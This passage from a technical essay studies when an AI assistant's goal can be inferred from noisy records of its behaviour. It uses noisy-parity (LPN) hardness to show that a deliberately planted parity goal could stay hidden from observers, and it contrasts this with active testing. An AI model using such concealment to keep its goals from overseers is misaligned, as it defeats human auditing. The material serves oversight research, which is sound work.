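bits, or 0.714 when η is 5 percent. Picking out one of 2¹⁰⁰ subsets takes 100 bits, so at n = 100 information theory asks for about 140 records instead of 100. By a standard approximation, roughly 175 are enough to make the answer 99 percent reliable.

The obstacle is the counting, because going through all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets is out of the question. A faster approach is to pick 100 independent records at random, hope that they are all correct, solve them by Gaussian elimination and test the answer on the remaining records. A random set of 100 records is free of errors only 0.6 percent of the time, so this takes about 170 attempts. A computer can make those in less than a second, which means that 5 percent noise does not protect a parity goal over 100 features. But the number of attempts doubles with every 13 or 14 extra features:

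| n | Records needed at 5% noise | Chance that n records are all correct | Time with clean records | Time by guessing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 140 | 0.6% | 1 millisecond | 0.2 seconds |
| 300 | about 420 | 1 in 5 million | 0.03 seconds | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | about 1,400 | 5 in 10²³ | 1 second | 600 trillion years |

At n = 1,000, an observer with clean records can work out the goal in a second. If the records have 5 percent errors, the observer needs only 40 percent more data to have enough information to identify the goal, but has no practical way to compute it. This comparison assumes a billion steps per second and a large pool of records to draw from.

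### From goal inference to LPN

A cleverer method might still exist. The reason to doubt it is that such a method would also solve LPN. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, write each LPN sample as a pair (u, y), where u is a random string of n bits and y is the parity of the bits of u that a hidden string selects, unless a random error has flipped it. Suppose someone had a fast method for inferring every parity goal from noisy records. They could recover the hidden string, and so solve LPN, in three steps:

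1. For each sample (u, y), write a row in which the situation is u and the recorded action is y.
2. Give the rows to the goal-inference method. They have exactly the probabilities they would have if a perfect optimizer had acted in random situations and a program had flipped some of its recorded actions.
3. Take the reward function that the method returns and look at the situation in which only feature i is present. If action 1 earns more there, bit i of the hidden string is 1. Repeat for every i.

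Copying the samples and reading off the answer take very little time, so if LPN has no polynomial-time solution, neither does goal inference for this class.

The difficulty extends to almost every subset. An analyst can turn any parity goal into a random one by picking a random subset r and adding the parity of r's features to each recorded action. The new rows describe an agent whose subset is s + r, which is equally likely to be any subset. A method that worked for only 1 percent of subsets would therefore succeed after about a hundred choices of r on average. The analyst would recognize the right answer because it disagrees with only 5 percent of the rows, and could then remove r to recover s.

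Not knowing the noise rate makes little difference either. Golowich and colleagues prove that a solver can try evenly spaced guesses for the rate and keep the answer that fits best, which multiplies the running time by roughly the number of samples.

Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026) summarize what is known about learning parities in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*. Parities are easy to learn from clean data, but fitting them to data with arbitrary errors is NP-hard. When the errors are random and occur at a constant rate below 50 percent, the problem is conjectured to be hard, and cryptographers rely on this conjecture. If it is true, a noise rate of 5 percent is enough to prevent goal inference in polynomial time. Cryptographic assumptions can fail, however. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models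 had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### The best known algorithms

The main idea for beating brute force is that two records add up to a third. If a perfect optimizer takes action a in situation x and a′ in x′, it must take a + a′ in the situation x + x′, where a feature is present if exactly one of the two situations has it. The observer can thus produce records of situations that never occurred. But a sum of two records is wrong whenever exactly one of them is. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove that the sum of k records is right with probability

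1/2 + (1 − 2η)ᵏ/2

At a noise rate of 5 percent, the sum modulo 2 of two recorded actions is correct 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for 16 actions and 50.3 percent for 50. Gaussian elimination fails because, with 100 features, it typically adds up about 50 recorded actions to find each bit of the subset, so each bit is hardly better than a guess.

Blum and colleagues found a way to get the same bits from much shorter sums, at the price of far more records. With 100 features in five blocks of 20, their algorithm works like this:

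1. Collect about 5.2 million records.
2. Sort them into bins according to the last block of features. There are 2²⁰ possible bins, or about a million.
3. In each bin, pick one record at random, add it to all the others and discard it. Records in the same bin have the same last block, so that block now contains only zeros.
4. Do the same for the fourth, third and second blocks. At least a million records remain, each the sum of 16 original ones, and only their first block can contain a 1.
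5. Look for a record in which feature 1 is the only feature present, which turns up about 63 percent of the time. Its action is a vote on whether feature 1 belongs to the subset, and the vote is right 59 percent of the time.
6. Repeat with fresh records until the majority is reliable, after about 400 votes. Then shift the order of the features and find the other bits in the same way.

The algorithm chooses which records to add without using the recorded actions, so the errors in each sum remain random. The whole procedure uses about three billion records, even though 140 records contain enough information.

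Using more blocks reduces the number of bins but lengthens the sums. Blum and colleagues balance the two with about ½ log₂ n blocks, which keeps each sum below √n records. The number of records and the running time then both grow like 2^(c·n/log n) for a constant c, slightly slower than exponential. But a rough calculation suggests that, at 5 percent noise, this basic version becomes faster than guessing and checking only when n reaches the hundreds of thousands.

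In 2005 Lyubashevsky reduced the data requirement by summing random groups of the original records to create the millions of extra records that the block method needs. These sums are noisier, so the algorithm takes longer to run. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that the two algorithms are still the state of the art after more than 20 years.

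| Method | Records | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination, clean records only | about n | about n³ |
| Trying every subset | a constant times n | about 2ⁿ |
| Blum and colleagues | 2 to the power c × n/log n | 2 to the power c × n/log n |
| Lyubashevsky | slightly more than n, such as n¹·¹ | 2 to the power c × n/log log n |

(The constant c differs between entries.) An observer of a parity goal can therefore use little data or somewhat reduce the computing time, but no known method runs in polynomial time.

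### Why averages contain no clue

Most noise-tolerant methods work with averages, such as how often an agent asks when a file is shared, because an analyst can correct those for errors.

Michael Kearns formalized this approach as the *statistical query* model. The learner asks for the probability that a correctly recorded choice has some property, such as "the file is shared and the assistant asks", and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual records. An analyst can estimate each answer by averaging about 1/τ² records, and can also estimate it from noisy records. So if a learner can find a goal quickly with statistical queries, it can also find that goal quickly under random noise.

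This approach fails for parity goals. The assistant whose subset contains three features asks in exactly half of all situations. It also asks in half of the situations where the file is shared, and in half of those where the request is also ambiguous. The analyst sees a deviation from 50 percent only after fixing all three features at once. If the subset contains 50 of 100 features, the analyst has to fix all 50, and no two records are likely to match on all of them.

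More elaborate queries do not help much. Any two different parities agree in exactly half of all situations, so they are uncorrelated, and only a few of them can noticeably affect the answer to any one query. With a tolerance of 0.001, which takes about a million records, at most 250,000 of the 10³⁰ subsets would give an answer that differs from a coin-flipping agent's by more than the tolerance. A theorem that Blum and colleagues quote from earlier work gives a general limit. At n = 100, a learner needs more than five billion queries, or at least one answer accurate to about one part in five billion, to predict a parity even slightly better than chance. This limit does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

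This limit also applies to clean data. Gaussian elimination avoids it by using the exact content of individual records, which makes it fast but unable to tolerate errors. Noise therefore rules out the one fast method, and the methods that can tolerate noise do not work on parities even when the data is clean.

Blum and colleagues showed that if the subset can include only the first log n × log log n features, up to a constant factor, their block algorithm finds it in polynomial time despite the noise, although no statistical query method can. They also studied queries about several records at once, such as the probability that two random records match in some way. They proved that any class a learner can partly learn with queries about groups of up to roughly log n records can also be partly learned with ordinary queries.

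### When the agent makes the errors

A program that records every choice correctly does not help if the agent itself errs 5 percent of the time. In the parity example the two actions differ in value by exactly 1, because the agent's choice does not affect what comes next. A Boltzmann-rational agent therefore takes the wrong action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β))

The agent's error rate is 5 percent when β = ln 19 ≈ 2.9. Accurate records of that agent have exactly the same distribution as records of a perfect optimizer with 5 percent recording errors, so inferring its goal is just as hard even without recording errors. Observation noise is responsible for the difficulty only when the agent itself makes no errors.

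Recovering the goal becomes easy again with exact access to the agent's policy. Someone who knows that the agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.95 in one situation and 0.05 in another can tell which action is rewarded in each, and 100 independent situations are then enough to recover the goal by Gaussian elimination. An observer with exact access can therefore use decision noise to infer the size of a preference, although the same noise can hide the whole goal from an observer who has only samples.

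Repeated visits to the same situation would also help, since a majority vote removes most of the errors. With 100 random features, however, the observer would need about 10¹⁵ records before any situation was likely to occur twice. (An observer who can choose the situations avoids this problem by testing each feature separately.)

### Predicting choices without knowing the goal

An analyst might predict what the agent does next instead of inferring its goal, which is often easier. If the same thousand situations keep recurring, the analyst can predict the choice recorded most often in each one, without any theory of what the agent wants.

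Prediction can also succeed when the goal is not identifiable. If no user in the record was in a hurry, we can't learn from it whether a user's hurry matters to the assistant, but predictions for users who aren't in a hurry don't depend on that. Blum and colleagues give a version of their algorithm for arbitrary situations. For each new situation, it either predicts the agent's choice or declines and waits for the recorded answer. With high probability, all its predictions are right and it declines only a limited number of times, even if several goals fit the record.

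In the original example, where all situations are equally likely, predicting the agent's choices is no easier than finding its goal. Suppose some fast method could learn from the noisy records of any parity agent to predict 51 percent of its recorded choices in new situations. To test whether feature 1 is in the subset, the analyst replaces that feature's value in every record with a coin flip. If the feature is not in the subset, the records still follow the parity rule and the method still scores 51 percent. If it is, the recorded actions are now unrelated to the altered situations, and no method can do better than 50 percent. About 40,000 test records are enough to distinguish the two scores. Repeating this for each feature gives the whole subset.

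The same argument applies to any fast method that can distinguish a parity agent from one that flips coins. If LPN is hard, an analyst with limited computing power cannot tell whether the record comes from an agent that achieves its goal 95 percent of the time or from one with no goal.

Proving that a set of records contains no hidden parity goal is also slow. Kothari and colleagues give the first algorithm faster than trying every subset for certifying that no subset matches noticeably more than half of the records. Its requirements are similar to those of the best methods for finding such a subset. They also prove that sum-of-squares optimization cannot match their algorithm, although this general technique captures the best known algorithms for parities with only a few features in each equation.

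Checking a proposed goal is easy compared with finding one. With 100 fresh records, the right subset will agree with about 95 and a wrong one with about 50. An insider who revealed the subset would therefore save an outside analyst the computation needed to find it, and the analyst could verify the subset without trusting the insider.

### Earlier uses in sequential decision problems

Computer scientists have built noisy parities into decision problems before, to show that learning to act well can be hard. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) uses a game between a learner and an opponent who follows a fixed but unknown policy. In each game, the opponent draws one LPN sample, plays the sample's random string one bit at a time, and then plays its noisy parity. At each step before the last, the learner decides whether to count the opponent's move. The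 learner wins if the parity of the moves it counted matches the opponent's final move.

With a noise rate of 5 percent, a learner who counts exactly the right moves wins 95 percent of the time. Any other fixed selection wins half the time, even if it includes just one extra move, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer. Bai and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method for learning the best response to every opponent would also solve LPN in polynomial time. The problem is hard because the opponent's last move depends on all its earlier ones. Against an opponent whose moves depend only on the current situation, learning the best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with known efficient solutions. The paper also gives efficient algorithms for finding an equilibrium strategy, which protects the learner against every opponent, so playing safely can be much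 easier than working out what a particular opponent is doing.

Golowich and colleagues use LPN to compare two tasks with hidden structure. Their agent receives detailed observations, such as images, that come from a small number of underlying situations. In the simplest version, there are two situations, numbered 0 and 1. Each observation contains a random string, the string's noisy parity with the situation's number added to it, and an encrypted copy of that number. A learner with even rough labels for the situations can add each label to the parity, which cancels the situation's number and leaves an ordinary LPN sample. A learner without labels has to compare two observations from the same episode, which combines the errors in their parities.

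Suppose the parity is wrong 49 percent of the time. With labels that are right 75 percent of the time, the learner faces an LPN problem with 49.5 percent noise. Without labels, the noise rises to 49.98 percent, and the learner needs about 600 times as much data, even with unlimited computing power. Golowich and colleagues prove that exploring some environments takes more computation than predicting outcomes in them, assuming that LPN becomes disproportionately slow to solve as the noise approaches 50 percent.

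Learning parity with noise (LPN) has been proved to stay hard when errors within a small batch of samples are weakly related, for noise close to 50 percent. This suggests that the hardness does not depend on perfectly independent errors, which matters for behavioral records because mistakes in the same conversation may well have a common cause.

Both papers study a learner that tries to act well or to explore, rather than the problem of inferring goals. The hidden subset in these papers belongs to an opponent or an environment, while the parity goal puts it in the agent's reward function.

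### Does any real system have a goal like this?

One objection is that no real agent would have a parity goal. In ordinary goals, a feature usually pushes in a consistent direction. If a wrong answer is more harmful when a file is shared, then the file being shared is a reason to ask in most situations. In a parity goal, changing any relevant feature reverses the agent's preference in every situation, so no feature is a reason for anything by itself. It is hard to imagine why a developer would train a system to behave this way. Ordinary training probably would not often produce such a goal by accident either, because it adjusts a model using averages over many examples, and those averages contain almost no information about a parity over many features.

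Worst-case arguments may also be a poor guide to practice. Golowich and colleagues point out that neural networks predict very well in practice, even though standard hardness results make learning with them look intractable. Natural data evidently has helpful structure that the theorems leave out, and natural goals may have such structure too.

Parity occurs in ordinary behavior. Whether a light is on depends on whether someone has pressed the switch an odd number of times, and an assistant told to change languages at every "switch" command will choose its language by the parity of the number of those commands. An observer can easily identify the rule in these cases because there are few plausible subsets of features to test. Hiding the goal takes a large and arbitrary subset of many features, which someone would probably have to put there on purpose. A programmer could do so in a few lines.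 A preference for simple goals would not rule out such a goal, since describing it takes only those lines and one bit per feature.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect this problem in most records of AI behavior. But if LPN is hard, the claim that modest noise only ever means collecting more data is still false, because it covers every goal that clean records would identify, and one class of goals is enough to refute it. Any method that infers goals quickly from noisy records must assume something about which goals the agent might have. For an assistant with ordinary preferences, it might assume that only a few features matter, or that each feature pushes in the same direction most of the time. An analyst who suspects that someone has deliberately hidden a goal cannot rely on either assumption.

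## How much noise, and for which goals, inference becomes hard

At a noise rate of 5 percent, no known method finds a parity goal over 1,000 features in a practical amount of time. Inference can still be practical if the noise rate is lower or the goal has a simpler form.

### How much noise a parity goal tolerates

Guessing and checking works when n randomly chosen records all happen to be correct, which has probability (1 − η)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−ηn). The exponent ηn is the average number of errors in n records. If that number is c × ln n for some constant c, the observer needs about n^c attempts, which is polynomial. A noise rate of order (log n)/n therefore does not make a parity goal qualitatively harder to infer. With 1,000 features, where one attempt takes about a second, the time grows like this:

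| Noise rate | Average errors in 1,000 records | Time by guessing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 seconds |
| 0.7%, which is (ln n)/n | 7 | 19 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 6 hours |
| 2% | 20 | 19 years |
| 3% | 30 | 500,000 years |
| 5% | 50 | 600 trillion years |

If the noise rate shrinks more slowly than (log n)/n as features are added, e^(ηn) eventually outgrows every polynomial. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives about e^(ηn) as the best known running time for rates well below 1/log n. At higher rates, including any constant rate, the best known algorithm is the block algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which takes 2^(c·n/log n) steps. At a rate of 1/√n, guessing and checking takes about e^√n steps. Cryptographic designs generally rely on LPN staying secure even below that rate, according to *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning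 Parities with Structured Noise* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers conjecture that LPN remains hard at noise rates as low as about (log n)²/n, where guessing and checking takes about n^(log n) steps. This running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that it outgrows every polynomial, but slowly. Only a factor of log n therefore separates the rates that are provably harmless from those that researchers believe are harmful. However, this distinction is of little use for judging a particular problem size. At n = 1,000, (ln n)²/n is 4.8 percent, almost the same as the constant rate of 5 percent, while at a million features it is 0.019 percent.

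The pattern of the errors can matter more than their rate. Suppose the recording program writes rows in pairs, and a check guarantees that at most one row in each pair is wrong. Let e₁ be 1 if the first row is wrong and 0 otherwise, and define e₂ the same way for the second row. Then e₁ × e₂ = 0 for every pair. Each error equals the recorded action plus the true parity (mod 2), so substituting these into e₁ × e₂ = 0 and multiplying out gives an equation in the unknown bits and products of two of them, such as s₃s₈. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge proposed treating each product as a new unknown, which makes the equations linear again. With 1,000 features there are 500,500 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination takes about four years at a billion steps per second, even if half the pairs contain an error. Han and colleagues report that the approach takes polynomial time if the data are plentiful and the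 errors are related within groups of a fixed size.

### Goals that depend on a few features

An observer who knows that only k of the n features matter can test every set of k features. For k = 3 and n = 1,000 there are 166 million sets, which a computer can test in seconds, and about 40 records with 5 percent errors contain enough information to pick out the right one. For any fixed k, the number of sets is polynomial in n, so noise does not make the problem qualitatively harder. But for k = 10 there are 2.6 × 10²³ sets. At a noise rate of 5 percent, it is faster to combine two guesses:

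1. Pick 200 of the 1,000 features at random, and assume that all ten relevant ones are among them. This is true about once in 12 million tries.
2. Pick 200 records at random, assume that they are all correct, and solve for the 200 unknown bits by Gaussian elimination. The records are all correct about once in 29,000 tries.
3. Test the answer on other records, and start again if it fails.

The full search takes about 85 years at a billion steps per second. If only five features matter, an observer who picks 100 features and 100 records for each attempt needs about five hours. The number of attempts grows roughly like (ηn/k)ᵏ, times a constant to the power k. At high noise rates, other methods need only about (n/k)^(k/2) steps. None of these running times is polynomial if k grows with n, even slowly.

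The observer may not know k, and estimating it first doesn't make the problem easier. Bshouty and Haddad prove in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* that getting even a rough estimate from noisy random records is as hard as finding the parity itself. The observer can still try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the computation takes too long. If no parity has fit by then, the observer can conclude only that the goal is not a parity of any number of features tried.

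Each situation can involve few features even when the goal depends on many. For example, 1,000 features might exist, with exactly k of them present in any one conversation, while the hidden subset can be of any size. Finding a parity goal from such records is called *noisy k-XOR*, or sparse LPN. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) describes what an observer can do in about n^O(k) steps. All four of its algorithms look for groups of records in which every feature appears an even number of times. In such a group, the agent's true actions add up to 0 (mod 2), whatever the hidden subset. If errors are rare and the group is small, the recorded actions usually add up to 0 as well, whereas those of a coin-flipping agent do so only half the time.

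The smallest such group is two records with the same k features. By the birthday paradox, the first match appears after roughly n^(k/2) records. Even with 5 percent noise, the two recorded actions will usually agree. At lower noise rates, the observer can use larger groups, which appear in smaller data sets. The table shows the trade-off for k = 5 and a noise rate of n^(−0.7), which is 0.8 percent when n is 1,000. The record counts leave out constant factors.

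| Method | Records | At n = 1,000 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | n^2.5 | 32 million | polynomial |
| Gaussian elimination on a subset of the features (2024) | n^2.2 | 4 million | polynomial |
| Bangachev | n^1.9 | 500,000 | polynomial |
| *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* | n^1.8 | 250,000 | about e^(n^0.1) |
| Trying every subset | 2n | 2,000 | 2ⁿ |

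Bangachev's counts are for detecting that a parity goal exists. Recovering the subset with the same algorithms takes up to n times as many records. Nobody knows whether a fast method could work with fewer records than these. A widely used heuristic, based on what low-degree polynomials of the data can detect, predicts that the problem is hard at every noise rate when there are fewer than n^(k/2) records. Several methods in the table already disprove that prediction because they use Gaussian elimination, which is not a low-degree polynomial. The gap between 2,000 and 500,000 records may therefore exist as much because nobody has found a better method as because none exists.

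### Goals in which each feature pushes one way

When each feature always pushes the same way, the simplest kind of goal is *linear*. The assistant adds up the weights of the features that are present and asks whenever the total exceeds a threshold. The situations in which it asks form a *halfspace*, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose 101 features matter equally, each is present half the time, and the assistant asks when more than half of them favor asking. One of these features, whether the file is shared, changes the decision only when the other 100 are evenly split, which happens 8 percent of the time. The assistant asks in 54 percent of conversations about shared files and 46 percent of the others. If 5 percent of the records are wrong, the recorded rates are 53.6 and 46.4 percent. Learning whether each of the 101 features favors or opposes asking, with about a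 0.5 percent chance of any mistake, takes about 3,000 of these noisy records, compared with about 2,400 error-free ones.

For a parity goal over the same features, both rates would be exactly 50 percent for every feature, with or without noise, so averaging fails. Averaging works for linear goals because, as C. K. Chow proved in 1961, no other yes-or-no rule has the same overall rate of asking and the same rate for each feature as a linear policy when all situations are equally likely. For other distributions of situations, Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 1996 that learns linear policies, also called halfspaces, despite random errors.

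A Boltzmann-rational agent with linear rewards is also easy to analyze. An analyst can fit its reward weights by minimizing a convex loss, where going downhill always leads to the best answer. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for reversed labels only adds a linear term to this loss, so it remains convex.

Abbe and Sandon (2018) measure the difference between the two kinds of goal by *cross-predictability*, the average squared correlation between two rules drawn at random from a class. Cross-predictability is about 0.004 for the 101-feature linear goals if each feature is equally likely to favor asking or answering, so a typical wrong guess resembles the truth a little and an algorithm can improve it step by step. It is 4 × 10⁻³¹ for parities over 101 features. Abbe and Sandon prove that certain deep learning algorithms fail whenever cross-predictability shrinks faster than the inverse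 of any polynomial in the number of features, even on functions that other algorithms learn efficiently.

### Uneven and adversarial errors

So far the errors have been equally likely in every situation. Linear goals lose much of their advantage when that changes:

| Errors in the record | Linear goal | Parity goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at one fixed rate | easy | believed hard |
| Random, at a rate that varies up to a limit below 50% | hard for some distributions of situations, if LWE is hard | believed hard |
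| Any pattern, in a small share of records | NP-hard to fit, and may not be identifiable | NP-hard to fit |

(LWE, or learning with errors, is a relative of LPN.)

The middle row describes *Massart noise*. For example, a program might misfile a fifth of the actions when the user writes in slang and none otherwise. With unlimited data we could still identify the policy, because the right action is recorded more often than the wrong one in every situation. But uneven errors can create or hide differences between averages, so the simple method above may give the wrong answer.

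In 2019 Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee for halfspaces under this kind of noise and any distribution of situations. The rule it finds disagrees with a fraction of the records at most slightly above the highest error rate in any situation. Suppose 1 percent of users write in slang, and the error rate is 20 percent for them and zero for everyone else. The best linear rule then disagrees with only 0.2 percent of the records, but the algorithm's rule is only guaranteed to disagree with at most about 20 percent. In 2022 Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren showed that no polynomial-time method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor, assuming that LWE is hard enough. Linear goals therefore become hard to infer once the error rate may vary in an unknown way.

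This result concerns the worst-case distribution of situations. When the features follow a bell curve, for example, polynomial-time algorithms find a rule close to the best one. An analyst with a linear model and an uneven grader may therefore still succeed, but has no general guarantee of success.

In the bottom row, an adversary chooses which records are wrong. In the example with 101 features, the other features tie in 8 percent of situations, and whether the file is shared decides the action. An adversary who reverses the recorded action in a random half of those situations changes 4 percent of the record. The altered record looks exactly like that of an assistant that ignores whether the file is shared and breaks ties by flipping a coin, so no amount of data or computing can tell the two assistants apart. Massart noise cannot hide the feature this way, because that takes an error rate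 of exactly 50 percent in the tied situations and Massart noise always stays below 50 percent.

The analyst might settle for a rule that predicts the record almost as well as the best linear rule, a task called *agnostic learning*. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes this as harder than ordinary learning because the examples need not fit any rule in the class. Even if some linear rule, or halfspace, matches 99 percent of the examples, finding one that matches 51 percent is NP-hard. Amit Daniely showed in 2016, under a strong form of the assumption that random k-XOR is hard, that allowing other kinds of rules does not help.

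### Goals that are hard to infer from perfect records

For some goals, no known method is fast even when the records are clean. One example is a policy with several triggers, such as "ask when the request is ambiguous and the file is shared, or when the user is new and the change is permanent." Each trigger is easy to understand, and logicians call such a list a DNF formula. *On Learning vs. Refutation* gives the best known running time for learning one from clean examples as roughly e^(n^(1/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

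Decision trees, which reach an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, are less difficult but still slow to learn. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm finds a tree with s endpoints in about n^(log s) steps. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) reports that nobody has improved on this algorithm for the original problem, and shows that an improvement would help solve hard problems in coding theory. These problems, like LPN, involve recovering messages from corrupted signals, so the difficulty of learning noisy parities is connected to a learning problem that has no noise.

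In an extreme case, the assistant encrypts each situation with a secret key and chooses based on whether the first bit of the result is 1. If the cipher is sound and no situation repeats, nobody without the key can distinguish even noiseless records of its choices from coin flips, so adding noise would make no important difference.

Inferring these goals does not necessarily require many records. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that a measure called the VC dimension determines how many examples are needed to learn a class of rules, but does not account for computing time. An analyst who fails to infer a complicated goal from a noisy record should therefore not assume that cleaning the record would help. Removing the noise would make large parities easier to infer, but not long lists of triggers unless someone finds a better algorithm.

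### How solid the hardness assumption is

No one has proved that LPN is hard. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous unproven conjecture in computer science. The evidence that LPN is hard is that researchers have long tried and failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

Such evidence can fail, as it did for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 1999 conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in its number of variables, n. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms take 2 to the power of about n log log n/√(log n) steps, which is only slightly less than exponential. It also shows that many results that relied on the hypothesis still hold under an older, weaker assumption, with slightly smaller exponents. An improvement of that size would not matter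 for parity goals, since only a polynomial-time algorithm would change the conclusion about them.

#### Learning with errors

LWE resembles LPN but uses larger numbers. For example, an agent might set a dial with 17 positions, numbered 0 to 16, by multiplying each feature of the situation by a secret weight, adding the results and taking the remainder after dividing by 17. If the weights are 3 and 5 and the features are 4 and 7, the sum is 47, so the agent sets the dial to 13. The observer's reading is usually off by a position or so, and might be 14. With exact readings, Gaussian elimination finds the weights. With these small errors, no one knows a fast method for large numbers of features and suitable dial sizes.

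In learning parity with noise (LPN), each recorded value is 0 or 1 and a few are flipped, whereas in learning with errors (LWE) nearly every value may be slightly wrong. The difficulty of LWE also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) gives subexponential-time algorithms for the case where errors never exceed a fixed limit.

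The hardness of LWE has stronger theoretical support than that of LPN. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding its shortest steps is difficult when the grid is described by long, nearly parallel ones. Oded Regev proved that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating those shortest steps in every lattice. LWE on random data is therefore as hard as the worst case of a well-studied problem. This connection also gives researchers a reason to attack LWE. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, but other researchers soon found an error in it.

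Regev's proof does not cover LPN, because it needs arithmetic with a large modulus and LPN uses modulus 2. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call it a central open question whether a similar proof can support the hardness of LPN. Earlier proofs of this kind show that LPN is hard if a decoding problem is hard in the worst case, but they apply only at noise rates very close to 50 percent, not at rates like 5 percent.

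There is better evidence that LPN has few easy cases. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) proves results of the form "if no fast method nearly always succeeds, then none succeeds even occasionally".

#### Goals that the slightest noise protects

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, describe a problem in which far smaller errors determine whether inference is hard. In behavioral terms, an agent takes d measurements of its situation, computes their weighted sum using secret weights, and responds with the cosine of that sum. The response rises and falls repeatedly as the sum increases, so it indicates little about the sum's size.

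Without noise, d + 1 records are enough to find the weights. Each response gives the weighted sum except for its sign and the number of full cycles. Because there is one more record than there are measurements, some known combination of the situations equals zero, so the same combination of the weighted sums does too. This gives one equation whose unknowns are signs and whole numbers. The LLL algorithm (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982), which finds fairly short steps in a lattice in polynomial time, can solve this equation if the responses have enough correct digits.

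The method needs more digits as d grows, so the error it can tolerate shrinks exponentially. At d = 100, rounding the responses to the 16 digits that computers normally store would make the method fail. Song and colleagues also proved that if the errors shrink only polynomially with d, any fast method would yield a fast quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. For large d, an error as small as the tenth decimal place can therefore turn a problem solvable in polynomial time into one that researchers believe to be intractable.

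#### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released a set of AI-produced results about lattices. The most prominent is a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are structured versions of LWE. In ordinary LWE, the features in each record are independent random numbers. Structured versions save space by deriving many records from a single block of numbers, roughly by rotating it. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks had ignored this structure, assuming it did not make the problem easier. The new algorithm exploits the structure when the blocks are extremely long.

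The algorithm takes N^O(log N) steps for a fixed number r of blocks of length N. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, first concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. After Anthropic published the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a power of r, a qualification that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. This matters because two US encryption standards based on Module-LWE keep N at 256 and increase r for more security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group that includes cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of these standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

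Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems based on either structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG adds that other results in the release strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured-lattice cryptography. The hardness results for uneven noise and for periodic responses rely on unstructured lattices, so they are at least as secure as they were before the release.

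None of this directly changes the case for LPN. The quantum algorithm depends on algebraic structure that LPN's independent random strings lack. The support for unstructured lattices does not extend to LPN either, because no known proof derives the hardness of LPN at a constant noise rate from that of LWE. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced on December 5 are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have not published the methods, and little of the internet's security depends on LPN, so the announcement is weak evidence about LPN in either direction.

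The lattice results show that regularities in the situations, like regularities in the errors, can make a problem easier. The argument that parity goals are hard to infer assumes that situations are drawn independently and at random. A test suite built by systematically varying a few templates may violate that assumption, so a parity goal that would be hard to infer from random conversations could be easier to infer from the suite's records.

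## What changes when the observer can choose tests or see more

The argument that a few percent of errors can hide a parity goal depends on *passive observation*, in which the observer sees whatever situations happen to arise. Under *active observation*, the observer chooses the situations and can easily find the same goal.

### Asking about one feature at a time

Suppose the observer stages a situation in which only feature 1 is present. A perfect optimizer takes action 1 if that feature belongs to the hidden subset and action 0 if it doesn't. The observer therefore learns one bit of the subset from one record, without combining equations.

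Suppose the noise rate is 5 percent. If the errors are *fresh*, meaning that each recording is wrong independently of the others, the observer can repeat each test and take the majority result. Eleven repetitions reduce the error rate for each feature to about 6 in a million. With 1,000 features, which is too many for any practical method that uses passive records, the observer can identify the whole subset correctly more than 99 percent of the time using 11,000 tests. With exact policy access, the observer needs to look at each single-feature situation only once.

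Repeating a test doesn't help if the errors are *persistent*, meaning that the same question always produces the same wrong record. A grading program that misreads a phrasing will probably misread it every time, and a language model at a temperature near zero will repeat its mistakes. About 50 of 1,000 single-feature tests would then give a wrong answer that majority voting can't correct, and one wrong bit is enough to ruin the inferred goal.

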